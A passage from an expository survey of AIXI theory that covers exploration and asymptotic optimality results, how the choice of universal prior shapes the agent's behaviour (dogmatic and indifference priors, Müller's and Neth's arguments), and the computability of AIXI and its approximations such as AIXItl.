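Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The theorem shows that, whatever the prior, the agent fails in some environment. Changing the prior only changes when the agent stops exploring, and therefore which environment it fails in. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the failure more narrowly to the possibility of choosing a bad prior.

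Bayes-optimal agents can explore enough in narrower classes of environments. Hutter proved that they are strongly asymptotically optimal if the environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, the agent's beliefs cover only such environments, and its horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an environment to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps take up a shrinking share of the future the agent cares about, so exploring is always worthwhile. The result fails if the horizon is fixed, even in these environments.

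### Why occasional random actions are not enough

The obvious repair is to make AIXI act at random now and then, for instance with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$. This probability goes to zero, yet over an unlimited life the agent still explores infinitely often. But suppose a door opens only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions in those cycles is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, so the agent may well never try the door at the right moment. If its random actions become rare more slowly, a door that opens less often defeats it in the same way. (The agent AIQI avoids this by keeping its rate of random actions constant, but then a margin of error always remains.)

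Exploring with single random actions also fails if a reward lies at the end of a long path. Leike's thesis concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, and for an entire horizon each time.

Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that lists all the deterministic environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. In cycle $n$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$, and for the next $\log n$ cycles it chooses its actions at random. In a million cycles it would start about 14 bursts on average, none longer than about 20 cycles. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and since there are infinitely many of them, one will sooner or later follow the best available policy by luck. With ordinary discounting, this makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments.

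None of the guarantees in this section limits how long an agent takes, and "sooner or later" can mean a very long time. If a reward lies behind one particular sequence of 30 left-or-right choices, the coin flips will probably not produce that sequence until the cycle number has more than 10,000 digits.

### Four ways to explore more

**Thompson sampling**, described earlier for bandits, also works in general environments with one change. After drawing an environment, the agent follows the best policy for that environment over a whole horizon before drawing again. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the horizon leaves out a tenth of the total discount weight, it lasts 230 cycles.

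Leike and colleagues proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the expected shortfall of this agent goes to zero. The idea is easiest to see in deterministic worlds. If the agent draws a hypothesis that predicts more reward than the true environment can give, it earns less than predicted and drops that hypothesis. Other hypotheses predict too little reward. The agent may not refute these while following the policies that are best under them, but it does so whenever it draws an environment whose best policy works well in reality, because it then earns more than they predict. The weight of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent keeps making such draws. In noisy worlds, a low reward may just be bad luck, and the actual proof uses a different, statistical argument.

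This guarantee, called optimality *in mean*, allows serious mistakes as long as they become less and less probable. It neither implies weak optimality nor follows from it. Leike's thesis leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, although later papers, including one by Cohen and colleagues, describe it as such. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to acting on the environment it has drawn. Suppose staying home gives a reward of 0.5 and going two steps away might unlock something better. After one step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, turning back is worth 0.45. An agent that has drawn an optimistic environment takes the second step regardless, which lowers the value to at most 0.405 if nothing is there, and this happens infinitely often.

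The method has a further guarantee in *recoverable* environments, where mistakes become easy to undo. If the discount is well behaved, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start grows more slowly than the number of time steps.

An agent that explores more can lose a lot of reward while it learns. In an example from Leike's thesis, one arm of a bandit is known to give slightly less than 1. One of the $n$ other arms gives 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the known arm gives 0.99, there are 1,000 other arms, the agent makes 1,000 pulls, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Compared with always pulling the best arm, a Bayes-optimal agent loses about 10 units of reward because it always pulls the known arm, while Thompson sampling loses about 500 because it searches for the best one.

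Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed **BayesExp**, a version of AIXI that sometimes seeks information instead of reward. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) sets out its rule. In each cycle, the agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring as well as possible. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it behaves as a knowledge-seeking agent for one horizon. Otherwise it maximises reward. The threshold falls slowly towards zero.

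This works only if the total amount of information is finite, and under the ordinary universal prior it is infinite. A slightly steeper prior makes it finite. The bursts of exploration then become rare, and between them the agent has nearly correct beliefs about the consequences of every course of action. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

BayesExp explores more widely than Thompson sampling, which tries only policies that are optimal in some environment to which it assigns nonzero probability. Suppose a sealed box contains a marble that has no bearing on reward in any environment in the class, and opening the box reduces reward. Thompson sampling will never open the box, but BayesExp may.

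**Inq.** The "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner" of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 paper also borrows from the knowledge-seeking agent, but it never commits itself to a burst. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each being the plan that would yield the most information in $m$ steps, including expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ cycles ago. In each cycle it takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

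$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V^{\text{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the information the expedition was expected to yield and $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it does what AIXI would do. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. One-step expeditions get at most 1/2, two-step expeditions 1/6 and three-step expeditions 1/12. The second term makes Inq explore less as it has less to learn.

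To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it three times in a row, which has a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because committing Inq to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply each time it set out, as happens with Thompson sampling. Inq instead decides afresh in every cycle, so its value stays close to that of its reward-maximising policy.

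The proof first shows that Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. This can happen only if Inq has little left to learn from even the most informative expeditions, so its beliefs must be nearly right about every course of action up to its horizon. The action that looks best to Inq is then nearly the best, and Inq almost always takes it. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones, provided that its horizon is bounded.

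**Optimism.** An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment consistent with its history. It either gets the reward it expected or learns that it was wrong. Sunehag and Hutter developed this idea for general environments, but the guarantee is weak optimality in a restricted set of environments. The earlier example of the safe and risky actions shows why some restriction is necessary. In every cycle, the history is consistent with the risky action starting to give reward in that cycle. An optimist would therefore try it every time and, if it never gave reward, would never collect the safe 0.5.

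All four agents modify AIXI's principle of maximising expected reward. Thompson sampling and optimism use a single environment instead of an average over environments, and BayesExp and Inq also explore to gain information. The exploration behind their guarantees therefore doesn't follow from that principle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies one of these guarantees to game theory. It proves that players who don't know what game they are in converge to an equilibrium if each is asymptotically optimal in mean, and it uses Thompson sampling to supply such players.

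### How Inq escapes an impossibility theorem

Inq, an agent from 2019, is strongly asymptotically optimal, although Lattimore and Hutter state in the abstract of their 2011 paper that no agent can be. The two results are compatible because the 2011 proof covers only deterministic policies, which give one action for each history.

The proof starts with an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. It uses a block of cycles long enough to carry more than a quarter of the total discount weight, which is 29 cycles when $\gamma = 0.99$. Whenever a deterministic agent is about to go down for a whole block, its value is at most 0.375, while the best value is 0.5. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is a cycle $T$ after which it never does it again. A second environment is identical except that after $T$, a full block of "down" makes every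 further "down" give a reward of 1. The agent acts as before, so it never discovers this reward and its value is at most 0.5, although going down would have a value of about 0.75.

If an agent randomises, there may be no such $T$. Its value is an average over its future random choices, so a small chance of going down for a whole block barely lowers that value. Over an unlimited life, the agent can still complete such blocks again and again.

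Discounting also matters. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal if the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. At age 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 cycles, so an agent of that age has to explore for about 1,000 cycles in a row. Each exploration takes up a fixed share of its life so far, so its average performance never recovers.

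| Guarantee | Kind of policy | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: impossible | Deterministic | Any computable discount |
| Weak: impossible | Deterministic | $1/(k(k+1))$ |
| Weak: BayesExp | Deterministic | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| In mean: Thompson sampling | Randomised | Any |
| Strong: Inq | Randomised | Bounded horizon, as with a constant $\gamma$ |

Nobody has settled whether a randomising agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that it can't, because its horizon may grow faster than it can learn. Inq is also incomputable, and no computable agent could have its guarantee because, much as in Putnam's argument, one can build an environment that rewards whatever the agent's program would not do.

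### Tests in small grids

For years, researchers studied these agents only on paper. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter built small versions of several of them and ran them in a square grid of tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for crossing an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. A "dispenser" tile gives 100 points with a fixed probability, but it looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only by stepping on it. The best policy is to go to the dispenser most likely to give points and stay there. The experiments were meant to illustrate how the agents behave, not to propose them as practical learning methods.

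Cohen and colleagues used the same software in 2019 to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles. Each grid had a single dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They averaged the results over 50 runs, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a search that sampled 600 possible futures per decision, and a planning horizon of 6 steps. In the small grid, the three agents did about equally well. In the large grid, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well and both beat Thompson sampling.

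The horizon of 6 steps probably explains the difference. In a 20-by-20 grid the dispenser may be 38 steps away. When Thompson sampling draws an environment whose dispenser is more than 6 steps away, its search finds no reward in any direction and it moves at random, whereas the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles. The result therefore reflects the shortened search more than the theory. The comparison did not include AIXI, so it can't show whether AIXI explores too little.

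### Trying everything

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues examined how the exploration required for asymptotic optimality affects the agent. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads towards near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, they prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries everything, meaning that in any situation that keeps recurring, it will carry out every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often.

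The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the plan is to walk off a cliff, and the agent carries it out only twice ever, although it keeps returning to the edge. Consider another environment that is identical to the true one until the agent walks off the cliff for the third time, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee must hold there too. The agent would never make the third attempt, so its experience would be the same as in the true environment. Every time it stood at the edge, a policy with value 1 would be available, but the agent's own value would stay below 1 by at least a fixed amount, because the true environment has no heaven. This shortfall would never vanish, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any other number of attempts.

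To prove the theorem, let $E$ be any event that the agent keeps having a recognisable opportunity to bring about, with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time. The agent takes such opportunities infinitely often, and the probability that $E$ has not happened after $n$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 attempts, this bound is about 1 in 23,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the power to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. For example, an autopilot that could no longer crash the aeroplane must have lost control of it.

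A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but it covers only opportunities that arise regularly. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the world contains a heaven. Leike's 2016 thesis had already stated the dilemma informally, in words suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

Like the asymptotic guarantees it is used to criticise, the theorem sets no time limit. The fatal experiments may become so rare that the agent survives for an extremely long time. The term "incapacitated" is also too strong for some of the cases it covers. An agent kept from a cliff by a fence could count as incapacitated, because destruction would no longer be accessible to it. But asymptotic optimality requires these experiments, so a designer who wants it for the sake of good results in the end has to accept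 them too.

### Defect or good sense?

Orseau's result first looked like a defect, because people had assumed that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way. His own example supports this reading, since the trips in it are tedious but harmless. An agent that made them less and less often would lose almost nothing in the long run and would find the reward of 1 if it ever appeared. Kim and Lee strengthen the point with a lemma proving that an agent which eventually comes close to the best value in every environment of the class also does so in the mixture. So even by AIXI's own beliefs, the extra exploration eventually loses little value. AIXI forgoes it because it would lose reward now, and its discounting gives the present more weight than a discovery in the distant future.

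Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, and they illustrate the other view with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent can't neglect any possibility, however improbable, so it would have to jump. If it survived, it would have to jump again, because the next jump might be different. AIXI weighs the chance of flying against the chance of dying, so it can refuse to jump and still try an unfamiliar food.

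The second view of the standard is more convincing. An agent can meet the standard by destroying itself, and can't meet it if it ever rules out a danger for good. That is not a sensible definition of rational behaviour, so AIXI's failure to meet it doesn't count against AIXI. But this doesn't establish that AIXI stops exploring at the right time. Genewein and colleagues note that an agent can lose reward by exploring too much or too little, and AIXI's only guide to the right amount is its prior. A commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that an agent with a good prior explores well without being forced to, and that forced exploration may not save an agent with a bad prior, because a harmful belief can survive the exploration and cause a disaster later. If that is right, defending AIXI's decision to stop exploring requires defending its prior.

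Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard, under which an agent should eventually perform at least as well as a mentor and leave dangerous exploration to that mentor. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward but sometimes lets the mentor choose the action instead of exploring by itself. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. With a bounded horizon, Mentee meets this standard, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. However, Mentee can't discover what dangerous actions lead to unless its mentor is willing to take them, and it is only as safe as its mentor.

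## How much of the behaviour comes from the prior

Defending AIXI's decision to stop exploring requires defending its prior, but Hutter's theory doesn't single out one prior. The weights depend on program length, which varies between universal machines. There are therefore infinitely many universal priors, and "AIXI" names a family of agents, one for each machine. A trait follows from the theory alone only if every agent in the family has it.

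### Why the machine matters little for prediction

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other with the help of an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates between them. If machine $U$ needs an interpreter of $c$ bits to run the programs of machine $V$, then for every string $x$

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c.$$

The same holds in the other direction with another interpreter. The two complexities of a string therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. This is the *invariance theorem*. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is proportional to the complexity of the source, so changing the machine shifts the bound by at most a constant. A 100-bit interpreter adds at most about 35 to the bound, however long the run.

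The constant can be enormous. Müller gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. If $s$ is the result of a million coin tosses, a random program on an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, prints $s$ with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But we can define another machine, $U_{\text{bad}}$, on which the one-bit program 0 prints $s$, while a program that starts with 1 does whatever the rest of it would do on $U_{\text{nice}}$. This machine is also universal, and it gives $s$ a probability of more than one half.

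A predictor using $U_{\text{bad}}$ initially expects $s$. The first symbol that departs from $s$ rules out the one-bit program. All the other programs are one bit longer than on $U_{\text{nice}}$, so their relative weights are the same, and from then on predictions are identical on the two machines. The absurd belief does little damage because the predictor can check it against the next symbol, whatever the predictor does.

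The invariance theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. Sterkenburg points out that for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but for any fixed sequence, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. On data from a computable source, the predictions of all universal predictors converge with probability 1, though for any two predictors there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

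### The dogmatic prior

An agent that chooses its actions can avoid the observations that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter use this possibility to construct a universal prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, such as always staying at home, they define a world $\nu$ that responds exactly as $\xi$ predicts as long as the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Once the agent deviates from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever.

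The ordinary mixture already gives this world some weight. Leike and Hutter raise it by forming a new mixture,

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight in $\xi'$, so it too is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

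With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives a belief of about 0.91 in $\nu$ and 0.09 in the ordinary mixture. While the agent obeys $\pi$, both make the same predictions, so its observations never change these beliefs, even after a million cycles.

If the agent deviates from $\pi$ and $\nu$ is true, it will never receive any reward again. If the ordinary mixture is right, deviating is worth at most 1, the highest possible value. Averaged over both cases, deviating is therefore worth at most 0.09. Obeying $\pi$ is worth whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for it, so obeying is the only optimal choice as long as that value is more than 0.1.

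In the earlier example, where a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one may give 1, the agent had good reason to experiment at first. If it is dogmatic about playing safe, it never tries the risky action, even if its other beliefs make it practically certain that it would give 1. It also learns nothing useful from watching others. It might see a thousand people leave home and prosper, but $\nu$ predicts this as well as $\xi$ does, because the threat applies only to the agent's own actions.

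Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ does the same, which is worse than random guessing. But an AIXI with a horizon of one cycle succeeds at this task. Once it has learned that the next answer prescribed by $\pi$ is wrong, it expects almost no reward from giving that answer, so the threat doesn't deter it from deviating. An agent with a longer horizon does worse because it follows $\pi$ to protect its future rewards.

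### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. On their modified machine, every program starts with $m$ extra bits that scramble the agent's actions. If there are two actions, left and right, a 1 in position $k$ changes the agent's $k$th action to the opposite one before the rest of the program receives it.

All strings of extra bits have the same weight. In a life of two cycles, the agent's actions are therefore equally likely to arrive as left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right, whatever it chooses. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties.

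This *indifference prior* gives a weaker objection to AIXI than the dogmatic prior does. It requires a machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits, so a life of a million cycles requires programs of more than a million bits. The result no longer holds if the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same. Solomonoff's predictor also loses its useful guarantees on such a machine, because the bound on its errors exceeds $m$.

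### Optimality relative to a machine

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards after the first 459 cycles carry less than one per cent of the total weight. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow the chosen policy for those 459 cycles, so AIXI's initial value differs from the policy's by less than 0.01 in every environment. With a fixed lifetime, the result extends to incomputable policies, and the imitation is exact.

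This also affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, since an agent's score is its value in a universal mixture and so depends on the choice of universal machine. If the measure uses one machine and AIXI another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent can get. One can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure so that AIXI scores badly, by giving a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, and any margin, some machine puts the policy's score within that margin of the maximum.

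Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for every universal prior, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For example, any policy that differs from always doing nothing must act at some point. Some computable environment leads up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent does nothing and 0 forever if it takes that action. The other policy does worse there, so doing nothing is Pareto optimal.

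Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments for its optimality. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless call the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice", because it is motivated from first principles. That is a fair defence of universal priors as a family, since there are reasons to include every computable environment and to favour short programs. But those reasons don't determine which universal prior to use, and AIXI's behaviour depends on that choice.

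### What every universal prior preserves

Some of the claims in earlier sections hold whichever machine one chooses, and others do not.

| Trait | True under every universal prior | Depends on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Beliefs follow Bayes's rule, and forecasts about the agent's own course of action become accurate | Whether it learns what other actions would bring, and whether it uses what a teacher shows it |
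| Planning | The agent compares plans up to its horizon | Whether it ever gives up a small reward now for a larger one later |
| Curiosity | Free information that leaves the rewards unchanged never lowers expected reward | Whether it ever explores |

Of the three behaviours, learning depends least on the prior, since even a dogmatic agent comes to predict its own experience correctly. But Hutter's argument about the teacher works only if the agent also acts on what it has learned. A dogmatic agent can learn a relation perfectly from examples and still give the answers its routine prescribes, as long as those answers earn enough reward.

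A dogmatic agent still plans, in the sense that it calculates the consequences of its options. In the earlier choice between left and right, an agent that is dogmatic about going left works out the consequences of going right, up to its horizon, predicts that they would be terrible, and goes left. An observer would see only a habit, and because the argument from reward was about behaviour, it doesn't establish that this agent has foresight.

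Of the three behaviours, curiosity depends most on the prior, because some priors can stop AIXI from exploring at all. Orseau had already shown that every Bayes-optimal agent explores too little in some environment. An agent with a dogmatic prior never explores in any environment where following the policy its prior favours keeps its expected reward above $\varepsilon$.

None of this refutes the premise that the best agent has whatever traits help it earn reward. A trait helps if it raises average reward, weighted by the prior, and for the dogmatic agent exploration lowers that average. The reasoning is valid whichever machine is used, but which traits help depends on that choice.

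### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and they consider excluding them by requiring a short interpreter in each direction between the chosen machine and some reference machine.

The rule works better against the indifference prior than against the dogmatic prior. For the indifference prior, the interpreter for running the reference machine's programs on the modified machine takes $m$ bits, which is too many if the agent lives long. For the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corresponding interpreter takes only 4 bits. The interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, so the rule excludes dogmas about complicated policies. But "always stay at home" is a very short policy, and a dogma about it would probably pass. The rule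 also requires somebody to choose a reference machine.

Comparing threats with promises strengthens the reply. For every world that punishes a deviation forever, there is another that rewards the same deviation forever. On most machines that people would call ordinary, the programs for these two worlds should be about the same length. The threat and the promise then roughly cancel, and the agent's decision depends on less extravagant hypotheses. This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour on an ordinary machine, but it isn't a proof, and it relies on a notion of "ordinary" that the theory doesn't define.

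### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to define naturalness mathematically, starting from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. One bit is enough to make $U_{\text{bad}}$ behave like $U_{\text{nice}}$ from then on, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs the whole of $s$ to behave like $U_{\text{bad}}$. Müller therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. Each bit in effect turns it into another machine, so the bits produce a random walk through the set of universal machines. The walk skips any bit that would lead out of this set. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, those shares could measure naturalness.

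The random walk between machines has no stationary probabilities. Müller constructed an endless chain of machines in which the walk passes from each to the next with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8 and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so the walk has at least that chance of following the chain forever and never returning. He compares the chain to a computer virus.

His second proof gives a deeper reason. Every machine's outputs can be relabelled by a fixed rule, such as exchanging all zeros and ones. The relabelled machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did, so the walk must give both versions the same weight, and a string must be as probable as its relabelled counterpart. Suitable rules connect any string with infinitely many others, and all of these would need the same probability, which can only be zero. A smaller set of machines can have stable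 shares, but its relabelled version then has them too, and the mathematics gives no grounds for choosing between the two sets.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because there are always several ways to encode the world in strings. His theorems cover only the random walk, and he reaches the wider conclusion by analogy. Something outside the mathematics, such as physics or the designer's purposes, might still favour one encoding. Sterkenburg observes that an argument for one encoding on such grounds would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns the world is likely to contain.

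Müller has since taken a different approach in his theory that algorithmic probability governs what an observer will experience next, which McQueen and Müller (2026) debate in *Realism about the external world*. A statistical claim counts as part of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Applied to AIXI, the same rule would keep the claim that its forecasts converge but discard most claims about what it does.

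### Can experience correct a bad prior?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that training a predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources may remedy this. This is a strong reply for prediction, because a hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind another, with odds of about a million to one against it, catches up as soon as the data favour it by 20 bits.

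Whether data can correct an agent's actions depends on what the data contain. Experience gathered while obeying the routine can't weaken a dogma, which is why the belief stayed at 0.91. A single forced deviation followed by any reward reduces that belief to zero. Training data in which the agent's own actions vary widely would therefore eliminate many dogmas, but not one that threatens punishment only for deviations after cycle 1,000,000, when training is over. Leike and Hutter's proof works for such a world with little change, and specifying the date takes only a few more bits. Broad experience protects an agent against dogmas that its prior contains by accident, but it can't make every universal prior safe.

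Another way to ease the problem of bad priors, according to Leike and Hutter, is to add exploration, as BayesExp does. They point out that BayesExp's guarantee doesn't depend on the machine. But an agent with the dogmatic prior would explore while believing it had a 91 per cent chance of losing everything. That belief could be correct, as it would be at the edge of a cliff, and before its first deviation the agent has no evidence about whether the danger is real.

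### Neth's dilemma

In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that two standard defences of Solomonoff's method are incompatible. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on a machine by saying that all universal priors lead to the same forecasts in the long run. They also say that computable approximations exist, in reply to the objection that nobody can compute the forecasts.

The guarantee of long-run agreement doesn't extend to the computable approximations, which are the only versions anyone can use. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may differ in which sequences they exclude. If the data come from a source that one allows and the other rules out, the two may disagree forever.

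For an agent that acts, the first defence fails even with unlimited computation. Two AIXI agents with different universal Turing machines can be in the same environment and behave differently forever, with one exploring and the other staying where it is, even though each correctly predicts everything that happens to it.

One answer to Neth is that the approximations are only calculating aids, and the agent's real beliefs are those of the universal prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs it could never compute or act on. Another answer is to accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible. These would converge, but they would all exclude some computable patterns from the start, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

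The remaining answer is to accept that a prior expresses assumptions about the world. Bayesians who regard priors as personal have always said this, so the dilemma doesn't trouble them. Sterkenburg gives similar advice to people who build learning systems. Every system they can build has an inductive bias, so he thinks it is more useful to work out which bias suits the task than to approximate a universal predictor.

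## What changes when computation is limited

No machine can consider every hypothesis, so a designer must choose an inductive bias, among many other things. AIXI avoids this choice by assuming unlimited computation. Whether its traits carry over to agents we could build depends partly on how far AIXI is from what a computer can do.

### Degrees of incomputability

For some questions that no program can settle, a program can still make guesses that eventually become correct and stay correct. To guess whether a given program will ever stop, a computer can run it, answer "no" in the meantime, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up right, but nobody can tell whether a "no" is final. Logicians call such a question *limit-computable*. Whether a program will keep printing symbols forever is harder to determine. A computer that answers "no" after a long wait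 may have to change its answer when the next symbol appears, and every method of guessing fails to settle on the right answer for some programs.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit-computable, because ordinary computers could not otherwise approximate it. Solomonoff's predictions meet this condition. Hutter had earlier claimed that AIXI's actions do too, but he and Leike found two obstacles.

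One problem is ties between actions. Improving estimates will eventually show which of two actions has the higher value, unless the values are exactly equal. In that case, the estimates keep getting closer but never establish that the values are equal. The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

The other obstacle is how Hutter's book defined value for an agent with an infinite horizon. Some programs in the universal mixture stop responding, as if the world had ended, and the definition counted only rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further reward. Under the book's definition, the agent chooses 0.01. It also has to work out which worlds go on forever, which is the harder kind of question. Leike and Hutter fix this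 by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the world ends afterwards.

| What a computer has to find | How close it can get |
|---|---|
| A nearly best action in a known, computable environment | It finishes with an answer |
| Solomonoff's forecasts | Right in the limit |
| The same forecasts without the programs that stop printing | On some universal machines, not even in the limit |
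| A nearly best action for AIXI, by the book's definition with discounting | On some universal machines, not even in the limit |
| A nearly best action for AIXI, by the repaired definition | Right in the limit |
| A nearly best action for a knowledge-seeking agent with a finite horizon | Right in the limit |

The results for knowledge-seeking agents come from Leike and Hutter's companion paper, which also describes a limit-computable agent related to BayesExp that is also weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI is incomputable because it has to consider every program as a possible environment. The first row shows that planning is not the cause.

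No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable. If AIXI were computable, then an environment that gives no reward while the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after any deviation, would also be computable. If this environment had a prior weight of 0.001, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour, while a deviation would always have an expected value of at least 0.001. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

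Limit-computability is a weak requirement, since it tells a designer with a fixed budget of computing time only that more time helps eventually.

### AIXI*tl*

Hutter proposed an agent called AIXI*tl*, where $t$ limits the computing time per cycle and $l$ limits the length of a program in bits. It searches for the best policy among all programs within these limits. In Hutter's 2003 article, each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn under AIXI's prior. A program could be selected because it overestimates its reward, so AIXI*tl* considers only programs that provably never do so.

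1. Before its first cycle, the agent goes through all strings of a certain length $l_P$ and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. It discards every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs for at most $t$ steps. A program that has not finished by then counts as claiming zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim, observes the result and starts the next cycle.

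There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. Suppose $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, and $t$ is a million steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is usually much longer, because a proof about a program is longer than the program.

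AIXI*tl* can justify at least as high a claim about its expected reward as any program within the limits whose own claim has a short enough proof. But a program may act well without a proof of how well it acts. A strong chess program has no proof of its expected winnings, so AIXI*tl* would exclude it. Hutter also notes that control can pass from one program to another partway through a plan, as if a new player took over a chess game halfway through.

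The argument that maximizing reward produces traits such as curiosity still holds here, but in a weaker form. AIXI*tl* compares the values claimed for short, fast programs, so it would explore, for example, only if one of those programs explores and can prove that this is worthwhile.

### An approximation that could play games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, approximates each of the two halves of the AIXI formula with a fast algorithm.

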